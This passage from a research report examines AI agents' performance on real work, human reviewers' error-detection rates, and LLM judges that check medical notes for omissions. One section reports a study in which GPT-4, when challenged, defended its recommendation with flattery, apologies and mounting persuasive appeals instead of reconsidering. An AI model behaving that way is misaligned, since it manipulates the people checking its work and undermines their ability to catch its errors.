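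The study has important limitations. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approach to the same question, which might have made them less receptive to another. They didn't grade a paper that a person had produced in six days, so the study doesn't compare agents with people under equal conditions. But the agents left part of their budgets unspent, which suggests that more time alone wouldn't have helped much.

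Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that one model or one set-up was responsible. But both models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rejections may not predict how the newer models would do.

### Freelance projects and professional tasks

AI agents have improved quickly at paid work, even where people judge the finished product. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects, including design, video and data analysis. People then judge whether each result is at least as good as the one a human professional delivered. At launch, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 41.3% for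 that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The increase from one project in 40 to two in five is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the verifiability view, which holds that work without an automatic score barely improves. It is compatible with weaker versions, because many parts of freelance projects can be checked. Mazeika and colleagues found that early agents often delivered corrupted files or left out parts of the work. An agent that learns to open its own files and compare them with the client's list can fix those problems without better taste in design. The single score doesn't show how much of the gain came from these fixes.

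GDPval scores, which come from experts' comparisons of AI and human work, have also risen from the original study's best of 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Many other published scores come from a version called GDPval-AA. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a language model grades the work in that version, so its scores aren't interchangeable with the experts' verdicts.

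Better scores on these benchmarks don't yet mean an agent can replace a colleague. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its general index of AI capabilities.

This is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. A freelance project comes with a brief written for an outsider, but an employee's task often depends on what the organization has tried before and what a particular manager cares about. So an agent can match a freelancer on many projects and still do worse than someone who has worked in the office for two years.

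### Does success fall as office tasks get longer?

METR's measure is most useful when success falls steeply as tasks get longer. The fall seems gentler on ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens and colleagues built over 3,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. Experienced workers from those occupations gave AI's attempts more than 17,000 ratings. Models did only somewhat worse on long tasks than on short ones.

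AI's success rate on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success meant producing work of minimally sufficient quality, which is a lower standard than matching a good professional.

When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a given improvement in success rate lengthens the time horizon more, which makes horizons difficult to compare between kinds of work. Suppose that each doubling of task length lowers success by ten percentage points in programming but only three in office work. If a new model does 15 points better on both, its 50% horizon grows by one and a half doublings in programming, to about 2.8 times as long. In office work it grows by five doublings, to 32 times as long.

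The flat link between task length and rated success has several possible explanations. A single bug may make a long program fail, while a reader may accept a long report with one weak section. Many long office tasks also consist of similar parts, such as ten short customer profiles, and the tenth may be no harder than the first. Raters may also miss more errors in longer work, in which case success would fall more steeply with length than their ratings suggest.

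### Is the gap widening?

AI can improve quickly at two kinds of work and remain much better at one of them. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours on checkable tasks and one hour on open-ended ones, and both double every 3.6 months. After 14.4 months, or four doublings, the horizons are 256 hours and 16 hours. The difference has grown from 15 hours to 240, but the ratio is still 16 to one. Open-ended work is still 14.4 months behind, because its horizon is now where the horizon for checkable work started.

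If the open-ended horizon instead doubles only every 7.2 months, it reaches four hours in the same period, while the checkable horizon reaches 256 hours. The ratio grows to 64 to one and the lag to 21.6 months. Progress on open-ended work is still fast, with the horizon more than tripling each year, but it falls further behind.

Scores out of 100 can give the opposite impression. If a model's score rises from 90% to 95% on a checkable test and from 30% to 47.5% on an open-ended one, the gap shrinks from 60 points to 47.5. But the checkable score had only ten points left to gain. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose by the same factor on both tests, from 9 to 19 on the first and from about 0.43 to 0.90 on the second. Saying that the gap is widening or closing therefore means little without giving the scale. For a firm planning which tasks to hand over, the most useful scale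 is probably the lag in months.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues say the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing. The CRUX research study is evidence of a gap, but it can't show growth because its results come from a single period. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such evaluations with newer models, which would help show whether the gap is growing.

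In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) offers more direct evidence by comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google, drawing partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Both horizons use a stricter standard, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted.

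If the comparison is sound, benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real tasks an agent can finish reliably. But the benchmark side is estimated from a general index of AI capabilities, and four months is a short time to measure a trend. The comparison is also between benchmarks and real work, not between checkable and open-ended work. Much real work at an AI company is programming with tests. Agents may struggle with it because the instructions are vague or the existing code is tangled, even when the result is easy to check.

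To find out whether the gap is widening, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same two sets of tasks, one checkable and one open-ended. The sets should cover similar subjects and take people about equally long, and they should stay private so that developers can't train on them. Experts would grade the open-ended work without knowing which model produced it. They should also regrade some older work each time, because their rising expectations could otherwise look like a lack of progress.

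Scoring the parts of one deliverable separately would be even better. For the deck that recommends a price cut, a program could check the figures and layout while experts judge the recommendation. If the figures became reliable in 2026 and the recommendation in 2027, the lag for that kind of deck would be about a year. This comparison would also avoid the problem that checkable and open-ended tasks usually come from different fields.

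Even a constant gap between the two kinds of work wouldn't prove that skill carries over from one to the other. Developers now train on rubrics and human preferences as well as on tests, so a new model may write better memos because it practiced writing memos. To isolate the effect, a developer could give one of two identical copies of a model extra training on mathematics and code. Experts would compare memos from both copies without knowing which copy wrote which. If they preferred the memos from the copy with extra training, some of the skill must have carried over. If they saw no difference, better memos would have to come from training on memos or on something closer to them.

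## How many errors human reviewers catch

An office that uses agents' work relies on people to catch the mistakes before a client does. In experiments, people who inspect spreadsheets find about 60% of the errors. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients found about a third of the errors. The two tasks are too different for this gap to show that people check AI's work less carefully than a colleague's.

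### People checking people's work

Spreadsheets provide the best baseline because researchers have studied for decades how well people inspect them. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that participants caught an average of 60% of errors across nine experiments with over 1,000 people. Proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of harder ones. A lone programmer inspecting code finds only 20–40% of the faults.

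Reviewers catch some errors much more often than others. In one experiment that Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest, fewer than 10% caught each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. More experience with spreadsheets doesn't seem to help much. In another study, more experienced inspectors worked faster but didn't find a larger share of the errors.

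Omissions are especially hard to catch. In Panko's example, people had to estimate the cost of building a wall with crews of two, and some forgot to multiply the labor cost by two. Every formula in such a spreadsheet can look reasonable even though the labor cost is half what it should be.

Adding reviewers helps, but less than one might expect. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes an experiment in which students caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in teams of three. If each student had an independent 63% chance of catching every error, three of them would together catch

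1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95%.

They fell short of this because people tend to miss the same errors. For example, suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each student catches 96% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. One student then catches 63% on average. Three students together catch nearly all of the easy errors but only 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the hard ones, which gives the observed 83% overall. A second reviewer therefore helps most if they know something the first doesn't.

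Participants in these experiments knew they were looking for errors, whereas office reviewers usually have other things to judge as well, such as whether a proposal is worth funding. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. The reviewers were experts, but peer reviewers also have to assess whether a paper is new, important and clearly written. The result suggests that a manager who reads a strategy memo for its overall merit may find far fewer errors than someone who checks it line by line. It doesn't give a general detection rate for research papers, because a single flaw may have been unusually hard to spot.

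Reviewers are also poor judges of how well they have done. Panko argues that people remember the errors they fixed but cannot know how many remain, so each correction makes them more confident in the work.

### Planted errors in AI drafts

Biro and colleagues tested reviewers of AI drafts in a 2025 study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes, they showed 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by an AI. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it in the simulation. Four of the drafts contained an error:

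- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. On average, they missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

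According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35–45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft without fixing the error. Edits therefore show that a reviewer read the draft, but it may still contain errors.

The study was small, and the physicians may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk. It had no comparison group that answered the messages without AI or reviewed drafts written by a colleague. The results therefore show that physicians can miss serious errors when they review drafts, but not that they would have made fewer errors by writing the replies themselves.

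A much larger experiment tested a task closer to clerical work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement giving the company's emissions for a certain year and category, "according to the AI". Participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers, not an AI, had written the statements so that they could control the errors.

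Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures that were in the table but belonged to a different year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which figures count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, a reviewer of an expense report may easily spot that $540 should be $450 but overlook that the firm doesn't reimburse that kind of expense.

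Participants did even worse on one of the correct figures. Only 21% accepted it, a false alarm rate of 79%. To recognize that it was correct, they had to know that emissions from purchased electricity can be counted in two ways. The participants were online workers, and an accountant who specializes in emissions would presumably have done better. The study is good evidence that reviewers without the relevant knowledge can both miss errors and reject correct figures, even when an objective answer exists.

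Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether prompting people to think critically helps them catch errors in longer documents. They gave 214 people five AI-assisted writing tasks, such as restructuring the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

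Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but their result differed significantly only from that of the what-if group, not from that of the group that got no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the no-prompt group to give accurate feedback. The evidence that such prompts help is therefore weak. Participants found the what-if prompt more helpful, although those who used it accepted the most faulty drafts.

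### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers often blame missed errors on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Beck and colleagues found some support for this. They surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task. Those with favorable attitudes toward AI later missed more errors, while skeptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so another difference between the groups might explain it.

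Automation bias seems to depend on who does the reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would commit another crime. When experts did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging for offices, although the physicians studied by Biro and colleagues were also experts on a familiar task and still missed most of the errors.

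People miss about 40% of the errors in spreadsheets, so missing an error in an AI's draft doesn't prove automation bias. A cleaner test would give two groups the same faulty draft and tell one group that an AI wrote it and the other that a colleague did. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human oversight, cites experiments with similar labels, in which people rated the same content as less accurate when it was labeled as coming from AI. People evidently don't trust everything a machine writes, but a reviewer can distrust a draft and still miss its errors.

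Reviewers also let errors pass to avoid the work of correcting them. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In an office, the person who finds a problem in an AI's draft often has to fix it, which makes it tempting to accept a doubtful paragraph.

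To reward accuracy, Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the top 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, though a larger one wouldn't have helped much if participants missed errors because they didn't understand the rules.

Fluent prose can make errors harder to notice. Naito cites psychological research showing that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to read. A confused junior employee often writes confusingly, so the reader knows to look more closely, but a language model can write as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right.

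In interviews with US public defenders for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some participants considered misleading summaries of real cases harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case, but misstate what the case says. A reviewer would have to read the case to catch that error, whereas a database search reveals an invented case in seconds.

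**Rare errors** are also easy to miss, because a reviewer who has read 50 sound drafts in a row expects the next one to be sound. Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have happened to the physicians in their study, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no error. Beck and colleagues tested the idea over a short run by making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, which had no effect on how well participants checked the next seven. But three figures are too few to rule out that reviewers become less alert over months of correct work.

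Rare errors can also make careful checking feel pointless. If *p* is the share of items that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of a reviewer's flags that are justified is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. If 20% of the items are wrong, 75% of the flags are correct. If only 1% of the items are wrong, about 11% of the flags are correct. A reviewer in the second situation could easily conclude that flagging is a waste of time, even though they are no worse at it.

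**Time pressure** has the clearest evidence from outside AI. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets in financial reporting, cites a study in which code inspectors caught far fewer errors when they read 750 lines an hour instead of 150. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

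Extra time doesn't always help. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between how long participants took and how accurate they were. When they adjusted for other factors, they found that slower participants missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. More time probably helps mainly people who know what to look for.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as AI takes over more of the thinking, reviewers have less first-hand knowledge of the subject and become less able to notice when the AI is wrong. Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about junior staff, but this effect would extend to experienced people too. The argument is plausible, but the experiments described here lasted an hour or two at most, so they can't show whether reviewers' skills decline over years.

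### When the AI explains or defends its answer

A reviewer might ask the AI whether it is sure instead of looking things up. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's answers this way. They analyzed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

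When the consultants asked for justification or questioned a result, GPT-4 often defended its original answer instead of reconsidering it. It first added statistics that supported its conclusion. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept the same recommendation. After further challenges, it used an even wider range of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport.

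Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, reports that the study included 244 consultants, so the 72 appear to be those who tried to validate the answers. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and newer models' responses may acknowledge mistakes more readily or may be more persuasive. The record of the model's tactics also doesn't show how often they changed a consultant's mind. It isn't always bad for a model to stick to its answer, because the answer is sometimes right.

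The more basic problem is that questioning the model gives the reviewer no independent evidence. If GPT-4 gets a brand's sales figure wrong, its defense of the recommendation will probably repeat the error. The reviewer would learn more by checking the company's accounts.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports a field experiment on whether written reasons make an AI's recommendations easier to check. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals submitted to a health challenge run by MIT Solve, a program that supports social innovation. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were not. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a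 written rationale.

The AI strongly influenced both groups that saw its recommendations. About 75% of their decisions matched the AI's, compared with 54% in the group that worked alone, according to Okoone, a consultancy that summarized the study in August 2026. To find out whether the AI's influence improved the decisions, the researchers compared them with the judgments of four experts.

In a conference abstract, Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but Okoone reports that only the recommendations without rationales brought evaluators closer to the experts. They agree that adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement. Okoone adds that when the AI recommended rejection, a rationale led evaluators to turn down more of the proposals the experts wanted to keep.

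The four experts' judgments weren't ground truth, because nobody yet knew which projects would succeed. The result also concerns reasons that evaluators couldn't easily look up, such as why a project might struggle to grow, but a reviewer can check a reason like "the quotation on page 2 expires on Wednesday" by reading that page.

### When review works

In some studies, human reviewers removed most of the errors from a machine's draft. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on software that turns speech into medical notes. In one study it cites, human review reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

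Several features of this task probably made the errors easier to catch. Clinicians remember what they said or what happened during the appointment, so they can check the note against their memory. Speech recognition also tends to produce errors that stand out, such as a wrong word in the middle of a sentence. And when more than half of the notes contain a serious error, reviewers are unlikely to assume the next one is fine.

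Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six physicians edit AI-written discharge notes for 50 emergency patients. One draft described procedures that nobody had performed, including fitting a splint. Five of the six physicians removed this description, and the least experienced one left it in. Each physician had written a note for the same patient in an earlier session that day, so they knew the cases better than a typical reviewer. One invented item is also too few to estimate a detection rate.

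The omissions were harder to interpret. Six drafts left something out, but in 21 of 36 cases the physicians had left the same item out of their own notes. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items weren't very important. Alternatively, physicians and the model may tend to miss some of the same things, which a physician's review wouldn't catch.

Three other physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced. They rated the edited notes as more concise than the raw drafts, but less complete (4.23 compared with 4.34) and less correct (4.38 compared with 4.45). The differences are small, and the raters often disagreed about correctness, but they suggest that when a draft is already good, a reviewer can remove or change things that were right.

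These studies suggest that review works best when the reviewer already knows what the document should contain. Sam, the office manager in the earlier example, would probably notice if the email to Dana listed 400 desks instead of 40, but an assistant who hadn't read the thread would have no reason to doubt the figure.

### Fabricated citations and the Deloitte report

Courts provide the best public record of AI errors that got past the people responsible for checking them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, lawyers filed a document citing ten cases that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with invented content. It has grown quickly:

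| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

The counts come from Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and Vaquill (2026), which adds that 1,492 of the latest total were in the United States. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) also found more filings with fabricated citations each year, despite better models and court penalties.

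Senior lawyers make these mistakes too. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a King's Counsel in Australia who had to apologize to a court for citing nonexistent judgments in a murder case. It also describes a US brief with nearly thirty defective citations. Some cited invented cases, and others misquoted or misdescribed real rulings.

These numbers aren't enough to calculate what share of errors lawyers catch, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing or judges overlooked. Some of the growth must come from more people using AI and more judges looking for its mistakes. Some of the filings also came from people representing themselves, who had no lawyer to check their citations.

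A quick database search would have exposed the invented citations. Most of the filers probably didn't run one, so the detection rate for a careful reviewer does little to explain what happened. If lawyers sometimes skip a check that takes a minute and protects them from public embarrassment, they presumably also skip the longer job of reading every real case to see whether it supports the argument.

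The Australian government commissioned a report on its welfare compliance system from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 and published it in July 2025. A researcher at the University of Sydney noticed that the report cited nonexistent academic works. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model.

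Neither Deloitte nor the government department caught these errors before publication. The researcher noticed them partly because the report attributed one of the invented books to a colleague whose work he knew. As with the emissions figures, relevant knowledge mattered more than seniority. The department said the corrections didn't affect the report's recommendations. That may be true, but outsiders can find a wrong citation much more easily than a bad recommendation, so the absence of complaints about the advice isn't strong evidence that it was good.

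### How many errors reach the reader

The number of errors that reach the reader depends on how many there were to begin with and on what share the reviewer misses. Naito expresses this as

*U* = *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

where *V* is the volume of work, *p* is the error rate and *d* is the detection rate. A more accurate AI lowers *p*. But if errors also become rarer, subtler or better written, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, which raises 1 − *d*.

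Suppose a financial report contains 1,000 figures. In one version, a person drafts it with an error rate of 4%, about what Panko found for spreadsheet cells, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. In the other, an AI drafts it with half as many errors, but the reviewer has come to trust the AI and catches only 20%:

| | Person's draft | AI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 40 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 24 | 4 |
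| Errors that reach the reader | 16 | 16 |

Although the AI is twice as accurate, just as many errors reach the reader. A manager who tracks only corrections would see them fall from 24 to four and might reasonably conclude that the reports had improved a lot. The manager might even cut review time, which would let more errors through.

There is a limit to how much weaker review can offset better drafting. If *p*₁ and *d*₁ are the old error and detection rates and *p*₂ is the new error rate, the reader sees fewer errors than before as long as the new detection rate is above

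1 − (*p*₁ / *p*₂) × (1 − *d*₁).

If a person's error rate (*p*₁) is 4% and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors (*d*₁), the reviewed report has an error rate of 1.6%. To match that, an AI with an error rate of 3% needs a reviewer who catches at least 47% of its errors, and an AI with an error rate of 2% needs one who catches at least 20%. If the AI's error rate is below 1.6%, its report has fewer errors without review than the person's has after review. Even if the World Economic Forum is right that better AI weakens oversight, readers could still get more accurate work.

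Higher volume can reverse this conclusion. If the AI in the table makes reports so cheap that the firm produces three times as many, 48 errors reach readers instead of 16, even though no report is worse than before. The increase matters more to a court or regulator that has to deal with all the errors than to a client who cares about the errors in one report.

Review also changes the mix of errors. Suppose a set of emissions figures contains 100 wrong digits and 100 violations of the counting rules. Reviewers who performed like those in Beck and colleagues' experiment would miss 18 of the wrong digits and 69 of the rule violations. Rule violations would then make up 79% of the remaining errors, up from half before the review. The finished work looks more accurate than it is, because review removes the errors that readers would notice most easily.

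Some errors also do much more harm than others. O'Kane and colleagues cite research on AI-written medical notes in which omissions were more common than inventions, but 44% of the invented sentences could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A firm should therefore consider the expected cost of the errors that remain, not only their number. Suppose a batch of memos contains 30 typos that cost $10 each and two bad assumptions that cost $20,000 each. If the reviewer catches 80% of the typos and 20% of the bad assumptions, the remaining typos cost $60 and the remaining assumptions cost $32,000 on average. Catching the rest of the typos would save only $60, while raising the detection rate for bad assumptions from 20% to 30% would save an average of $4,000.

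## How well AI systems check other AI systems' work

The best AI reviewers catch roughly 70–80% of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers. They are much worse at noticing omissions. In a large test on medical notes, ordinary LLM judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. Using several models helps, but the gain is limited because they miss many of the same errors.

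### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model given a prompt that contains instructions, the work to check and usually the material it is based on. For a meeting summary, the prompt might include the transcript and ask for a score from 0 to 10 for accuracy and completeness. The developer then picks a cut-off, such as sending any summary that scores 7 or below to a person.

Researchers can measure how good a judge is in two ways. One uses pairs of documents that are identical except for a single error. The judge scores each document separately, and the researchers count how often the flawed one gets the lower score:

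paired discrimination = share of pairs in the right order + ½ × share of ties

If the judge orders 50 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 30 and gets 20 wrong, it scores 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The other way to test an AI judge is to give it one document at a time, because an office never has an error-free copy for comparison, and compare how often it flags flawed documents with how often it flags sound ones. This is harder for the judge than telling which document in a pair is flawed. Suppose it correctly scores a flawed summary 7 and the error-free copy 8. If it also gives 7 to many sound but clumsily written summaries, any cut-off that catches the flawed one will also flag those.

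### Why judges miss omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, used both methods on notes like those AI "scribes" draft from recorded medical consultations. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one flawed note. The flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and contained something added or altered in the other 202.

Clinicians' own notes couldn't serve as the answer key. All 98 notes compared with their transcripts had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of about 7 per note in one collection and about 11 in the other. The researchers instead used AI to list the facts in each transcript, audited the lists, and corrected the notes to match.

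A test of eight judge designs varied three choices: whether to ask only about accuracy or also about completeness, whether to ask for a verdict or a score, and whether to ask once or eight times. Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

None of the eight judge designs was useful on single notes. Two flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. The design with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Rewording the prompt and letting software optimize it mostly changed how readily the judge flagged notes, without making its flags much more informative.

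According to the researchers, omissions are harder to catch because they leave nothing in the note to look up. The exact figures depend on the model, and most of the tests used one GPT model with its reasoning turned off. A Gemini judge had the same weakness, but one design flagged about 20% of notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 1–4%. Letting the GPT judge reason at length raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also improved on added and altered content, so the gap between omissions and other errors remained.

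### Listing the facts and checking each one

The remedy is to replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many closed ones. The researchers' version has four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It doesn't see the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. A second call removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
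3. A model checks whether the note records each fact, then looks again at any that seem to be absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For a patient allergic to the antibiotic clindamycin, the third step includes the question "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" A model can answer that by searching the note.

The software that optimized prompts arrived at the same idea independently. Its best prompt told the judge to list the facts and check them within a single call, which worked only when the judge had enough room to reason. The two methods compare as follows with the best of the ordinary designs:

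| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Four-step check | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single call that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score below 10 |

The single call costs about five cents a note and the four-step check about 45 cents. The four-step check saves the reader work because it points to the allergy, while a reader given only a score of 9 has to go through the transcript again.

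The closed questions matter more than the list itself. An ordinary judge that was given the list but still asked for one overall score closed only about a third of the gap with a fact-by-fact check. Averaging the answers also loses most of the information. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes an average. In one comparison at the same false alarm rate, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the faulty notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

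Even the improved methods miss most omissions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The four-step check would flag about 49 of them and 22 of the complete notes, so 69% of its flags would be right. But 151 of the 929 unflagged notes would still have an omission. That is 16%, compared with 20% of all the notes, so passing the check is weak evidence that a note is complete. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages, a different task, caught a similar share of errors, about a third.

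Both methods failed almost completely when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The four-step check caught none of 57 such cases and the single call caught four. An office equivalent is a meeting summary that mentions a new supplier in the background paragraph but leaves the change out of the list of decisions, so someone who reads only the list will miss it.

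The four-step check is also worse than an ordinary judge at spotting made-up findings, because a text can include them and still contain every listed fact. A firm that used it would need a separate check for accuracy.

The advantage shrank on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. These notes left out more than the test notes did. The four-step check's false alarm rate rose to 22.4% and the single call's to 44.2%. With a new cut-off, the single call caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 5.2%, while the ordinary judge caught 29.9% at a rate of 9.8%. The researchers didn't reset the four-step check in the same way, so its usefulness on real notes remains unproven.

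The lead author, Sebastian Fox, lists an address at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and his team designed the four-step check. Fox was also the physician who compared it with an ordinary judge on ten notes where the two disagreed. He sided with the four-step check every time, without knowing which verdict came from which. However, the study reports that the judge from the team's own production system scored only 0.518 on omissions, and the team released its test pairs and prompts for others to check.

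### Using the same steps for meeting summaries

Like a clinical note, a meeting summary condenses a conversation, and a transcript can supply the list of facts to check it against. For a meeting, the list would contain decisions, the conditions attached to them, deadlines and who agreed to do what. If a manager said "let's go with Northfield unless the price changes", the choice of supplier and the condition would be separate entries, so a summary that recorded only the choice would fail the check for the condition. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) already uses a similar method for meeting minutes, splitting them into single facts and having a judge check them.

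*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested ways of finding omissions in 80 pairs of meeting summaries. Each method was scored by how often it rated a summary with an omission as more suspicious than a complete one, so chance is 0.5. Asking a small model eight times whether anything was missing scored 0.55. Checking whether the summary supported one named fact scored 0.64, which is still poor.

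One method for checking whether a summary includes a particular fact from a transcript scored 0.76–0.83. It changes the fact in the transcript, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability, as it should if the summary includes the fact. However, much of this signal came from the wording, and adjusting for harmless rephrasing lowered the scores to 0.59–0.62. Someone also has to choose which fact to test.

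Choosing which facts matter may be harder for meetings than for medicine, where everybody agrees that an allergy is important. Even in the medical study, two AI models working without a grading guide hardly agreed on which details were critical (Cohen's kappa was 0.18). After the researchers wrote a guide, a different pair of models reached 0.66. A firm would need a similar guide for its meetings.

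Old summaries could supply some of this knowledge. Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a system to predict which sentences in a patient's record clinicians include in their summaries. It then lists the important sentences that an AI's summary doesn't cover. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed that its suggestions included an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system built on language models. These counts don't show how many suggestions the clinicians rejected. A firm with years of good minutes could try the same approach, although the system would also learn from the flaws in those minutes. If they never recorded who objected to a decision, the system wouldn't learn to flag missing objections.

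### Planted errors in research papers

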